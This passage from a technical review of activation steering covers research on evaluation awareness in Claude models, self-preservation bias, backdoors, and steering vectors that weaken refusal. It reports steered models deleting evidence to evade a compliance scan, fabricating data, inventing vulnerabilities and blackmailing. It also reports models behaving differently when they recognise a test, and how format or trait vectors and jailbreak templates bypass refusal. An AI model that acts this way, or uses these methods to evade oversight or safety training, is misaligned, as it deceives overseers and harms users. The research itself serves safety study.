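where u is the feature's direction scaled to length one, N is the average length of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength. All ten features had the same s within an experiment. The prompt-pair vectors shared a multiplier instead, so their lengths differed. Anthropic set the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect on behaviour that didn't make the text fall apart, and long conversations required a lower strength. The analysis also left out transcripts that a classifier had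 marked as garbled. That removes obvious breakdowns, but a steered model may reason badly in perfectly fluent text.

### More misbehaviour in some scenarios

The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that seem to give the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Anthropic also used scenarios about research sabotage and financial crimes.

| Scenarios | Replies mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited |
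|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 5% for most vectors, 8 to 9% at most |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All of the vectors significantly reduced stated awareness in the honeypots. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same length as the real ones. These reduced stated awareness by less and produced no misaligned actions. The control is especially important because the unsteered model never misbehaved, so its rate of misaligned actions could only rise, and a disturbance unrelated to testing could have raised it. The random features make that unlikely for the SAE vectors, but they are a poorer match for the prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied.

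In one honeypot, a company's AI assistant has been passing proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything, and its reply did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the testing-versus-conversation vector, one of the prompt-pair vectors, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have impaired its reasoning.

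The researchers also steered the model in 50 automated audits, in which another model acts out a situation over several turns and then scores the result. The strongest awareness vectors raised the scores for concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start to pursue harmful aims of its own.

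Even so, the steered Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering. Almost any of the vectors eliminated its stated awareness of being tested, and under some of them it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 in the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

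### A weaker effect in Claude Opus 4.5

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 described similar experiments. Anthropic had not trained this model on anything resembling a honeypot, yet it mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. The researchers steered at the middle layer with a strength of 0.25, roughly the highest they could use before strange outputs became noticeable. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, steering at this strength rotates the activation by about 14 degrees.

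In the automated audits, suppressing test awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing random features increased it by less. Anthropic inferred that some of the effect, but probably not all, occurred because steering pushes the model out of distribution. In the transcripts, the steered model showed more of the mildly concerning misbehaviour already present in the unsteered model, but no new or extreme kinds.

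The effect of the awareness vectors is therefore smaller relative to random features than relative to the unsteered model. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, the two comparisons gave the same result because steering with random features produced no misaligned actions.

The other tests of Opus 4.5 gave mixed results. Steering had no effect on misbehaviour in the research sabotage scenarios or in a set about framing someone for a crime. Blackmail increased slightly under some awareness vectors but not under random ones. Anthropic also tested sycophancy, meaning a reluctance to contradict the user, and willingness to help a company mislead its users. Several vectors made the model worse on these tests, some made it better, and random vectors sometimes moved the scores just as far. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, but warned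 that the vectors and tests differed between the two models.

Accuracy on practical biology questions did not change significantly when the researchers suppressed either awareness or refusal. They ran this test to look for sandbagging and found no sign of it. The result is also evidence that the steering did not broadly damage the model, although damage that would disrupt long agentic work may not affect multiple-choice accuracy.

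### The method in 2026

Anthropic continued to use the method in at least five system cards between September 2025 and April 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, it steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1. This isn't necessarily a weaker intervention than a strength of 0.25 at one layer, because the changes add up across layers. Anthropic found that one vector, again the contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits. The other awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in the sabotage, crime and blackmail scenarios, even where stated awareness of being tested fell substantially.

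The Opus 4.6 experiments also tested whether steering removes the model's awareness of being tested or only stops the model from mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each blackmail transcript and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common despite falling a good deal. If that measurement is right, a steered test may understate how badly the model would behave in real use, because the model still partly recognises the test.

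The measurement probably overstates awareness, though, because a transcript counted as aware if the oracle found awareness at any one of its 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly found awareness at 2 percent of tokens, independently, about 64 percent of transcripts would count as aware even if none were. The oracle was also interpreting activations that the steering had made unnatural.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview using three new steering vectors and a better-matched control. The control vectors were made with the same procedure as the real ones, but from neutral pairs unrelated to safety, such as a sentence about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Suppressing awareness of being tested in an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic found only limited effects on deception, and no transcript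 scored above 4 out of 10 for it, even under steering.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which was released later that month, quotes passages reporting that steering had a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, though still a modest one. The steered model sometimes fabricated data or claimed to be human. In one case it failed to find real vulnerabilities in a codebase and inserted invented ones. Anthropic called the results moderately concerning because they suggest that some of the model's honesty may depend on the situation resembling a test. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, and its review noted that the researchers would have liked more time to explain the evaluation-awareness results.

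Recent models still show the evaluation awareness that the method targets. Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, made evaluation awareness its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It also describes tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which Meta's model Muse Spark named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

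### Lost awareness, general compliance or damage

One interpretation, which would make these experiments most useful, is that the steered model acts as it would if it thought nobody was testing it. A model need not be scheming to behave differently when tested, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The Sonnet 4.5 results fit this interpretation fairly well, because steering increased misbehaviour in the two sets of scenarios where the model nearly always mentioned a test but not in the one where it seldom did. The Opus 4.5 results fit less well, because steering didn't change the model's behaviour in the sabotage scenarios.

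But the vectors might also make a model more compliant in general. Suspicion is useful outside tests because it can lead a model to decline a request that seems fake. Suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could therefore make the model more gullible with everyone. The kinds of misbehaviour that increased most were going along with harmful instructions and cooperating with misuse, as this explanation predicts. Anthropic considered a related possibility for Sonnet 4.5, that its vectors mixed awareness with alignment, but thought this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. However, vectors with harmless-looking labels can lower refusals too, which weakens that argument.

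Harmful requests that the model does not take for a test could help distinguish the two explanations. Steering should have little effect on these requests if it works by removing awareness, but its full effect if it works by pushing the model towards compliance in general. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions with Mythos Preview. Ordinary coding work contains few harmful requests, however, so testers would have to add some without making the sessions look staged. The closest existing test measured sycophancy and deception of users in Opus 4.5, and the model rarely mentioned being tested there. Several awareness vectors worsened its scores, which favours general compliance over lost awareness, but random vectors had effects of similar size, which makes the result hard to interpret. Testers could also remove any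 overlap between the awareness vectors and the refusal direction and then repeat the audits. Anthropic had refusal vectors for Opus 4.5 but used them only on the biology questions.

The third explanation is that steering damages the model by putting it in an unnatural internal state. Controls that use random vectors only partly address this, because they can't rule out damage specific to the awareness vector, which could, for example, activate one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described. Evidence from unsteered models doesn't have this problem.

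Some evidence that test awareness affects behaviour does not depend on steering. Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered replies to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Among replies that never mentioned a test, activity in the four awareness-related features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a stronger result from work at Apollo Research that edited a model's written reasoning. Removing statements about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. The edits could change more than the model's view of the test, but edited reasoning is still text, so unnatural activations seem unlikely to explain the whole effect.

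### Two experiments on open models

Researchers outside the large companies can run these experiments on models with public weights, and their results differ from Anthropic's. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor, with the same performance figures. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favours keeping the old system when it plays that system, but favours replacing it when it plays the successor. If models were hiding a bias because they recognised the test, suppressing that recognition should raise this rate.

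| Model | Unsteered | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

The rate did not rise in either model, and Migliarini and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that awareness distorted their measurements. But there was little awareness to suppress, since a keyword search found statements about being tested in only about 1 percent of the unsteered outputs. Steering Nemotron in the other direction was more informative, because self-preservation fell by almost 17 points when stated awareness rose to 5.2 percent. That suggests the model behaves differently when it treats a scenario as a test, even if it rarely did so without steering.

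Steering the Qwen model in either of two opposite directions lowered the rate. A model that answered at random would score 25 percent, so steering that only made Qwen's decisions more erratic would move its rate from 33 percent towards 25 and look like an improvement. The unsteered rate also had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance. A random-vector control would have helped to settle this, but Migliarini and colleagues don't report one.

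In the other experiment, a belief about grading made the model behave worse. In 2026 researchers built a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would. Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to cause a death or leak company secrets in invented scenarios, and less truthful on a set of trivia questions. On coding tasks where the answers were accidentally available in the project's history, the model looked them up in 15 of 100 attempts, compared with 11 without steering and 6 when steered towards human grading. However, steering towards automated grading also made the model deceive and manipulate less in text-based games.

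A smaller replication, using two of the invented scenarios and the trivia questions, also tested a random vector of the same length. It steered in both directions along each vector, although the direction labels for the random vector are arbitrary.

| Measure at strength 0.3 | Towards human grading | Towards automated grading | Random vector, one way | Random vector, other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
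| Causes a death | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Leaks secrets | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| Truthful answers | 88% | 80% | 85% | 86% |

The effect on truthfulness seems specific to the grading vector, because the random vector barely changed it. The evidence for a specific effect on leaking is much weaker. The random vector moved the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the grading vector, and in one direction it caused just as much leaking. At a strength of 0.1, both vectors moved the rate by 16 points. One random vector can't show how widely such effects vary, but it shows that a large change in a misalignment score can have nothing to do with the vector's meaning.

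The replication also separated who does the grading from what earns a good grade, because scripts usually check for a correct answer, while people may judge overall quality. At the lower strength, steering in either direction with the part of the vector about who was grading left the first scenario's rate at 72 percent. The part about what the grader rewards moved it from 56 to 78 percent. So much of the effect of a vector built to represent one belief about a test may come from another belief.

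Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which describes experiments that steered open models towards and away from test awareness, notes that models may comply with harmful requests more readily when there seem to be no real consequences. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a version of the same study, reports that the effect on safety differed between models. If a model takes tests less seriously than real work, suppressing its test awareness could improve its score, and a tester who expected only hidden misbehaviour might mistake the improvement for a failed intervention.

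## Steering strength and the loss of coherent answers

A steering vector works only within a limited range of strengths, so Anthropic had to set its steering strengths by trial and error. If the strength is too low, the model behaves much as usual, and if it is too high, replies become repetitive, drift away from the question and eventually turn into incoherent text. The range differs between vectors, models and requests, so a tester has to find it each time.

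### Making a vector from contrasting prompts

Two sentences are enough to make a steering vector. The post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes one built from two otherwise identical sentences, one calling a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl and the other calling it a hawk. Subtracting the activations at "hawk" from those at "owl" gives a vector that might push a model towards the wrong answer when someone asks what a caracara is.

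A steering vector made from a single pair of words captures every difference between them. Averaging over many prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, gives a difference-of-means vector, which cancels out whatever the two sets of prompts share but keeps any unintended difference between them. If the prompts that show caution are also longer, the vector will partly represent length. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied widely across inputs for every behaviour they studied, and that on some inputs it was the opposite of the intended one. Models were also easier to steer towards answers in a particular position or with a particular token, which suggests that some vectors had captured these incidental features.

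A steering coefficient taken from one experiment is of little use in another. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scaled their vectors to the layer, much as Anthropic did, but the largest coefficient α that left the text intact varied across behaviours, from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### A formula for the useful range

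Xu and colleagues turned their manifold hypothesis into a formula for how coherence depends on dose. They define validity, D(α), as a number between 0 and 1 that describes how reliably the remaining layers decode a steered activation, averaged over inputs that the model normally handles well. Their formula is

D(α) = (1 + (α − m)² / L)^(−p).

Here m is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the manifold. L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and is larger when the vector runs along the manifold than when it cuts across. The exponent p controls how steeply validity then falls. m, L and p have separate values for positive and negative coefficients, because a model may be easier to steer in one direction than the other.

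Validity then enters two further equations:

preference = (aα + c)·D(α) + b

utility = k·D(α) + b′

Preference is the model's tendency towards the target behaviour, and utility is its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer, both measured in log-odds. The constant a depends on how well the vector lines up with the target behaviour, and the other constants set the starting levels. The steering strength α therefore affects preference both through the term aα and through the loss of validity, but affects utility only through validity.

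Suppose that m = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and a = 1. At coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the effective push αD(α) is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the coefficient from 2 to 4 would therefore weaken the intended effect and remove more than half of the remaining validity. With p = ½, the push would level off instead of falling. In the experiments, preference typically rose in a straight line at low coefficients, then bent and flattened out. Utility peaked near a coefficient of zero and declined on both sides. Xu and colleagues found curves of much the same shape when they scaled up a trained change to the weights instead of a vector.

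Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to these curves for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, testing psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts that the model had to work into its answers. The fits explained 94 to 99 percent of the variation in preference on average, depending on the model and type of intervention, and 98 or 99 percent of the variation in utility. But a good fit is weak evidence for the manifold itself, because the utility equation has eight adjustable constants, counting both directions, and an equation that flexible can fit most smooth humps.

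The measure of utility is also indirect. Xu and colleagues wrote two opposite answers to each request and calculated utility from the total probability the model assigned to both. This is closer to perplexity than to a judgement of whether the model's own answer makes sense.

The same experiments suggest that the choice of vector matters as much as the steering strength. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with relevance and fluency, difference-of-means vectors scored 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen. Xu and colleagues also trained vectors to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable, and these scored 1.65 in each model. An earlier training method scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen, so most of the improvement came from training the vector, not from the new method.

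### What 23 methods cost

Yang, Jiang and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers, whatever the question. For each of 500 concepts, another model wrote 72 pairs of example answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair.

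Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects. Six required little enough computation to test for all 500 concepts: relevance to the question, fluency, knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness and two measures of social bias. The other five were tested on 50 concepts and covered language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. To combine the results, they expressed each loss as a share of the metric's full range and took the unweighted average.

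No activation-editing method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage on this average. The most effective of these methods, A-PSR, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across the eleven metrics. The result for prompting hardly depends on how the metrics are weighted. Across a million random weightings, it held in more than 99.8 percent of cases, and in about 90 percent when the weightings favoured just a few metrics.

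These results are for the larger model, with questions in English and 50 text concepts. Yang and colleagues set each method to the strength that best balanced its scores for concept, relevance and fluency, each of which runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | How it works | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
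| Simple Prompt Steering | Fixed instruction to include the concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | Trained vectors at all layers, strength varies by token | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | Vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| DiffMean | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE | One sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SSV | Vector trained on example answers | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
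| StepODESteer | One step along the slope of a learned function | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Random | Difference of means with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

ReFT-r1 reduced relevance the most, by nearly half the scale, and StepODESteer reduced fluency the most. In the smaller model, full fine-tuning instead reduced relevance the most (0.68), and LAT, which extracts the main direction of variation between contrasting examples, reduced fluency the most (0.47).

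The fixed instruction leaves the activations unedited, but it still lowered relevance by half a point, since an answer that has to mention an unrelated concept is bound to stray from the question. Some of the relevance lost under steering must therefore come from the task itself. Fluency is a better sign of damage from an unnatural internal state, because the fixed instruction did not reduce it, while every vector method in the table except the random control reduced it by at least 0.10.

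The random control caused almost no loss, which suggests that the vectors' content causes the damage. That conclusion holds only if the random vectors were as long as the real ones. The difference between two random halves of the same data is naturally short, so it would need rescaling to match the length of the real vectors.

To measure the effect on knowledge, Yang and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against steering strength instead of reporting a single drop in score for each method. At some low strengths, steering raised the smaller model's score above its unsteered level. The gain disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the vector, so it probably came from the concept interacting with the test questions rather than from a general benefit of weak disturbances.

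Side effects also tended to grow when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The vectors came from English examples, but they mostly kept their intended effect in these languages. In the smaller model, the loss of fluency caused by difference-of-means vectors rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A strength that is safe on the prompts used for calibration may therefore be too high for other prompts.

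### Side effects within fluent text

Staying within the coherent range avoids broken text but still changes behaviour in other ways. Ong and colleagues measured these changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring every reply on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and use of analogies.

They first found a coefficient range for each vector in which the text stayed coherent. Each sampled reply's perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by at most 20 percent, and at least 30 percent of the reply's content had to be unique, which excludes heavy repetition. They then steered at five strengths within the range, on 96 prompts with four replies at each strength, and had another language model score the replies from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line of score against coefficient. The average slope, M, is one cell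 of a matrix whose rows are the steered behaviours and whose columns are the measured ones. Multiplying M by the width of the coefficient range gives the total change in score.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy also made the model take more initiative. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, but that control covered only six cells of the matrix. A single contrast, between more elaborate and terser answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation.

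Many effects were not mutual. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, yet steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. This limits the common safety check of comparing two vectors by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it cannot predict when the two effects in a pair will have opposite signs, and even its best version explained at most 23 percent of the variation.

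Ong and colleagues tried to predict the matrix without steering the model. From one to two thousand ordinary replies, they fitted a matrix W that estimates what an activation will become four or five layers later, and a probe r for each behaviour, which is a direction that detects the behaviour in ordinary text. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W·vᵢ)·rⱼ,

the strength with which the vector, once it has passed through those layers, activates the probe.

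The predictions were better than chance but imprecise. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.79 to 0.91 set by measurement noise. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, a difference within the margin of error. How much the measured behaviour usually moves under any steering was a better predictor of an effect's size, but knowing this requires having already steered the model.

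The method could help testers decide what to check first, but they would still have to check it. The scores may also be unreliable. Two language-model judges agreed closely with each other, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, the main judge met the agreed standard on only four.

### Picking the right answer and writing one

A model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test after its written answers have deteriorated. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this while trying to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Their November 2026 post, *Ghost Hunt*, covers 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters.

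The people most at risk are users of "abliterated" models, downloadable models that someone has altered to remove the refusal direction. The weights of these models all differ from the originals, so comparing the two would not reveal an added backdoor.

Harabor and colleagues steered backdoored models along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect them. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

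The scoring method for these benchmarks probably explains the gap. The tester often compares only the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D. If steering raises the probability of a meaningless token to 90 percent, leaving A with 6 percent and the other letters with less, the test still records A as the model's answer. The model would usually produce the meaningless token if asked to write freely.

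Longer answers widen the gap, because the model generates each token from the ones it has already written. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of derailing the text, about 63 percent of 100-token answers would go wrong, compared with 1 percent of one-token answers. Five of the eleven metrics that Yang and colleagues used rely on the probabilities of fixed answers, so the average across all eleven may understate the damage to written answers.

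The usual measure of success against backdoors is similarly flawed, because it counts only how often the model still produces the backdoor's exact output. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a model counts as fixed if its unwanted refusal changes from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". A model that can no longer answer ordinary questions also counts as fixed.

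### Following a curve instead of a straight line

Increasing the steering strength can produce a different effect instead of a larger one. In an extreme example from a November 2026 note by John Hewitt, one vector makes the model perform four different tasks at four strengths. A straight line through activation space can pass through regions with different meanings, and the coefficient determines where along that line the model's activations end up.

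In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this with simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only about 22 percent of the radius from the centre, where all seven days are almost equally close.

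They instead steered along the loop. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with successive points on the curve. The model's most likely answer then moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they steered along the straight line, the answer jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens became more likely than any sensible answer in some tasks.

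To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, which is good evidence that the curve reflects something the model uses. The method also worked on grids of arbitrary words that the model learned from its prompt, and in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. In the video network, straight-line steering blurred the car, while the curved path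 moved it smoothly uphill.

These tasks are much simpler than the ones safety testers care about. The answers have a known order, the researchers could label each activation with its correct answer, and the language tests measured only the probabilities for a single next token. Nobody has labelled points between "this is a test" and "this is real", and a curve that keeps the probabilities for one token natural may not keep a long answer coherent. A model of which activations are common in ordinary text might remove the need for labels.

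The comparison also leaves out the strongest steering, because both paths start and end at the same averages and neither goes past the end point. Ordinary steering often goes past that point because it adds αv to whatever activation the prompt produced. Some methods designed to follow the shape of activation space have done poorly on open-ended answers. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including Spherical Steering, which rotates activations without changing their length. In the larger Gemma model, Spherical Steering raised the concept score by only 0.03 points and lowered fluency by 0.07.

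## Harmless steering vectors that lower refusal

Steering can change which requests a model refuses even when the model stays fluent and knowledgeable. Several groups have found this with vectors unrelated to harm, including one that makes a model answer in a data format.

### Nine traits in six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, a survival instinct and self-awareness (knowledge of being a language model). One of the traits, opposition to LGBTQ rights, is not harmless, but none concerns refusal. They derived each vector from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer letter. They added the vectors to six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and gave each model 100 harmful requests. They sent the requests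 both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates, one that bans the usual refusal phrases and one that dictates the reply's opening sentence. Another language model judged the replies, and incomprehensible ones did not count towards the attack success rate.

Steering raised that rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The big changes came with the templates, where increases often exceeded 30 points, compared with changes usually below 15 points on plain requests. Vectors for sycophancy and openness mostly raised attack success, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. This is good evidence that steering doesn't simply damage the model, since damage should weaken refusal whichever way the vector points.

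In the paper's leading example, Qwen2.5-14B fulfilled 4 percent of harmful requests without steering, 42 percent when steered towards self-awareness, and 80 percent when the researchers also used a template. The 38-point increase from steering alone is far above the usual range that Li and colleagues give for plain requests. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers (Li and Kasneci, 2026), reports an increase of only 8.1 points for the same model, trait and layer at a steering strength of 1.5. The follow-up used a different judge, which may explain part of the gap, but the smaller figure fits the rest of the evidence better.

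Li and colleagues also report that steering barely affected general ability, which would rule out broad damage as the cause of lower refusal, but their evidence is mixed. Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and Gemma-7B scored below chance on it even without steering. On the trivia test, every Qwen model scored exactly the same with every vector at every strength, so the steering may not have been active. In the follow-up, steering Qwen2.5-14B away from self-awareness lowered its score on the same test by 9.5 points.

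### Overlap with the refusal direction

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is geometric. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one and found by the method of Arditi and colleagues. Adding a vector v at strength m changes the activation's component along r by

m(v·r) = m‖v‖cos(v, r).

A steering vector pushes the model away from refusal if its cosine with the refusal direction is negative, whatever trait the vector was built to represent, and towards refusal if the cosine is positive.

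To test this, they measured how steeply attack success rose with steering strength for each vector, and fitted a straight line of that slope against the cosine. They then removed the overlapping part from each vector,

v′ = v − (v·r)r,

and steered again. These results are for the template that dictates the opening sentence. The shifts are averages over all traits and strengths, ignoring whether attack success rose or fell.

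| Model | Variation in slope explained by cosine | Mean shift, full vector | Mean shift, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicts the side effect very well in five of the six models. Qwen2.5-3B hardly responded to steering with this template, so there was little variation to predict. In its other two conditions, the cosine explained 66 and 88 percent of the variation. These percentages are rough because there were only nine vectors per model, but a general disturbance would not have made the side effect depend on the angle to the refusal direction. The same angle predicted over-refusal in the Qwen models. The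 self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, made them decline fewer harmless requests, and the anti-LGBTQ vector, which points towards it, made them decline many more.

Yet removing the overlap eliminated only about 11 to 25 percent of the shift, averaged over the three conditions for each model. The two findings are compatible if the measured direction is one of several that control refusal. A vector that opposes this direction probably opposes the others too, so the cosine is a good predictor even though most of the effect comes through directions the researchers did not remove. Later layers may also rebuild the missing component from what remains. The overlapping part still has an unusually large effect for its size, since a vector with a cosine of −0.2 keeps 98 percent of its length after the removal.

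Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, because the fitted line was steepest in Qwen2.5-32B. This conclusion is less certain because the cosine ignores the vector's length and the researchers didn't scale their vectors to each model's activations. A strength of 1.5 may therefore be a proportionally larger change to one model's activations than to another's.

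### The first few words of the reply

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied steering that a developer might use in a product. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying replies, to reduce over-refusal. They also built a JSON vector from prompts with and without a request for JSON, to produce well-formed output. The compliance vector reduced Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 percent to 1 percent, and the JSON vector raised the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were valid JSON from 61 percent to 74 percent.

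Both vectors also weakened refusal on 400 harmful requests sent without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised attack success in Llama-3-8B from 2 to 38.5 percent, which is not very surprising, since the vector was built to point away from refusal. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised attack success in Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 percent, although nothing in its training pairs concerned refusal.

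Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the reply. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

Safety training mainly affects how a reply opens, so steering that makes a different opening more likely can bypass most of its effect. A format vector does this especially directly, because a reply that begins with a bracket can't begin with the usual apology.

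To check this, the researchers ran 125 harmful replies, written by another model, through the steered and unsteered models and compared their predictions at every token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, and the difference then stayed low even though the steering continued throughout. This result doesn't explain why the predictions changed, since any intervention that suppressed refusal would probably show the same early peak.

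Their account of the cause resembles the overlap account. Suppose the model refuses when a score w·h is above zero, where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering turns the score into

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v),

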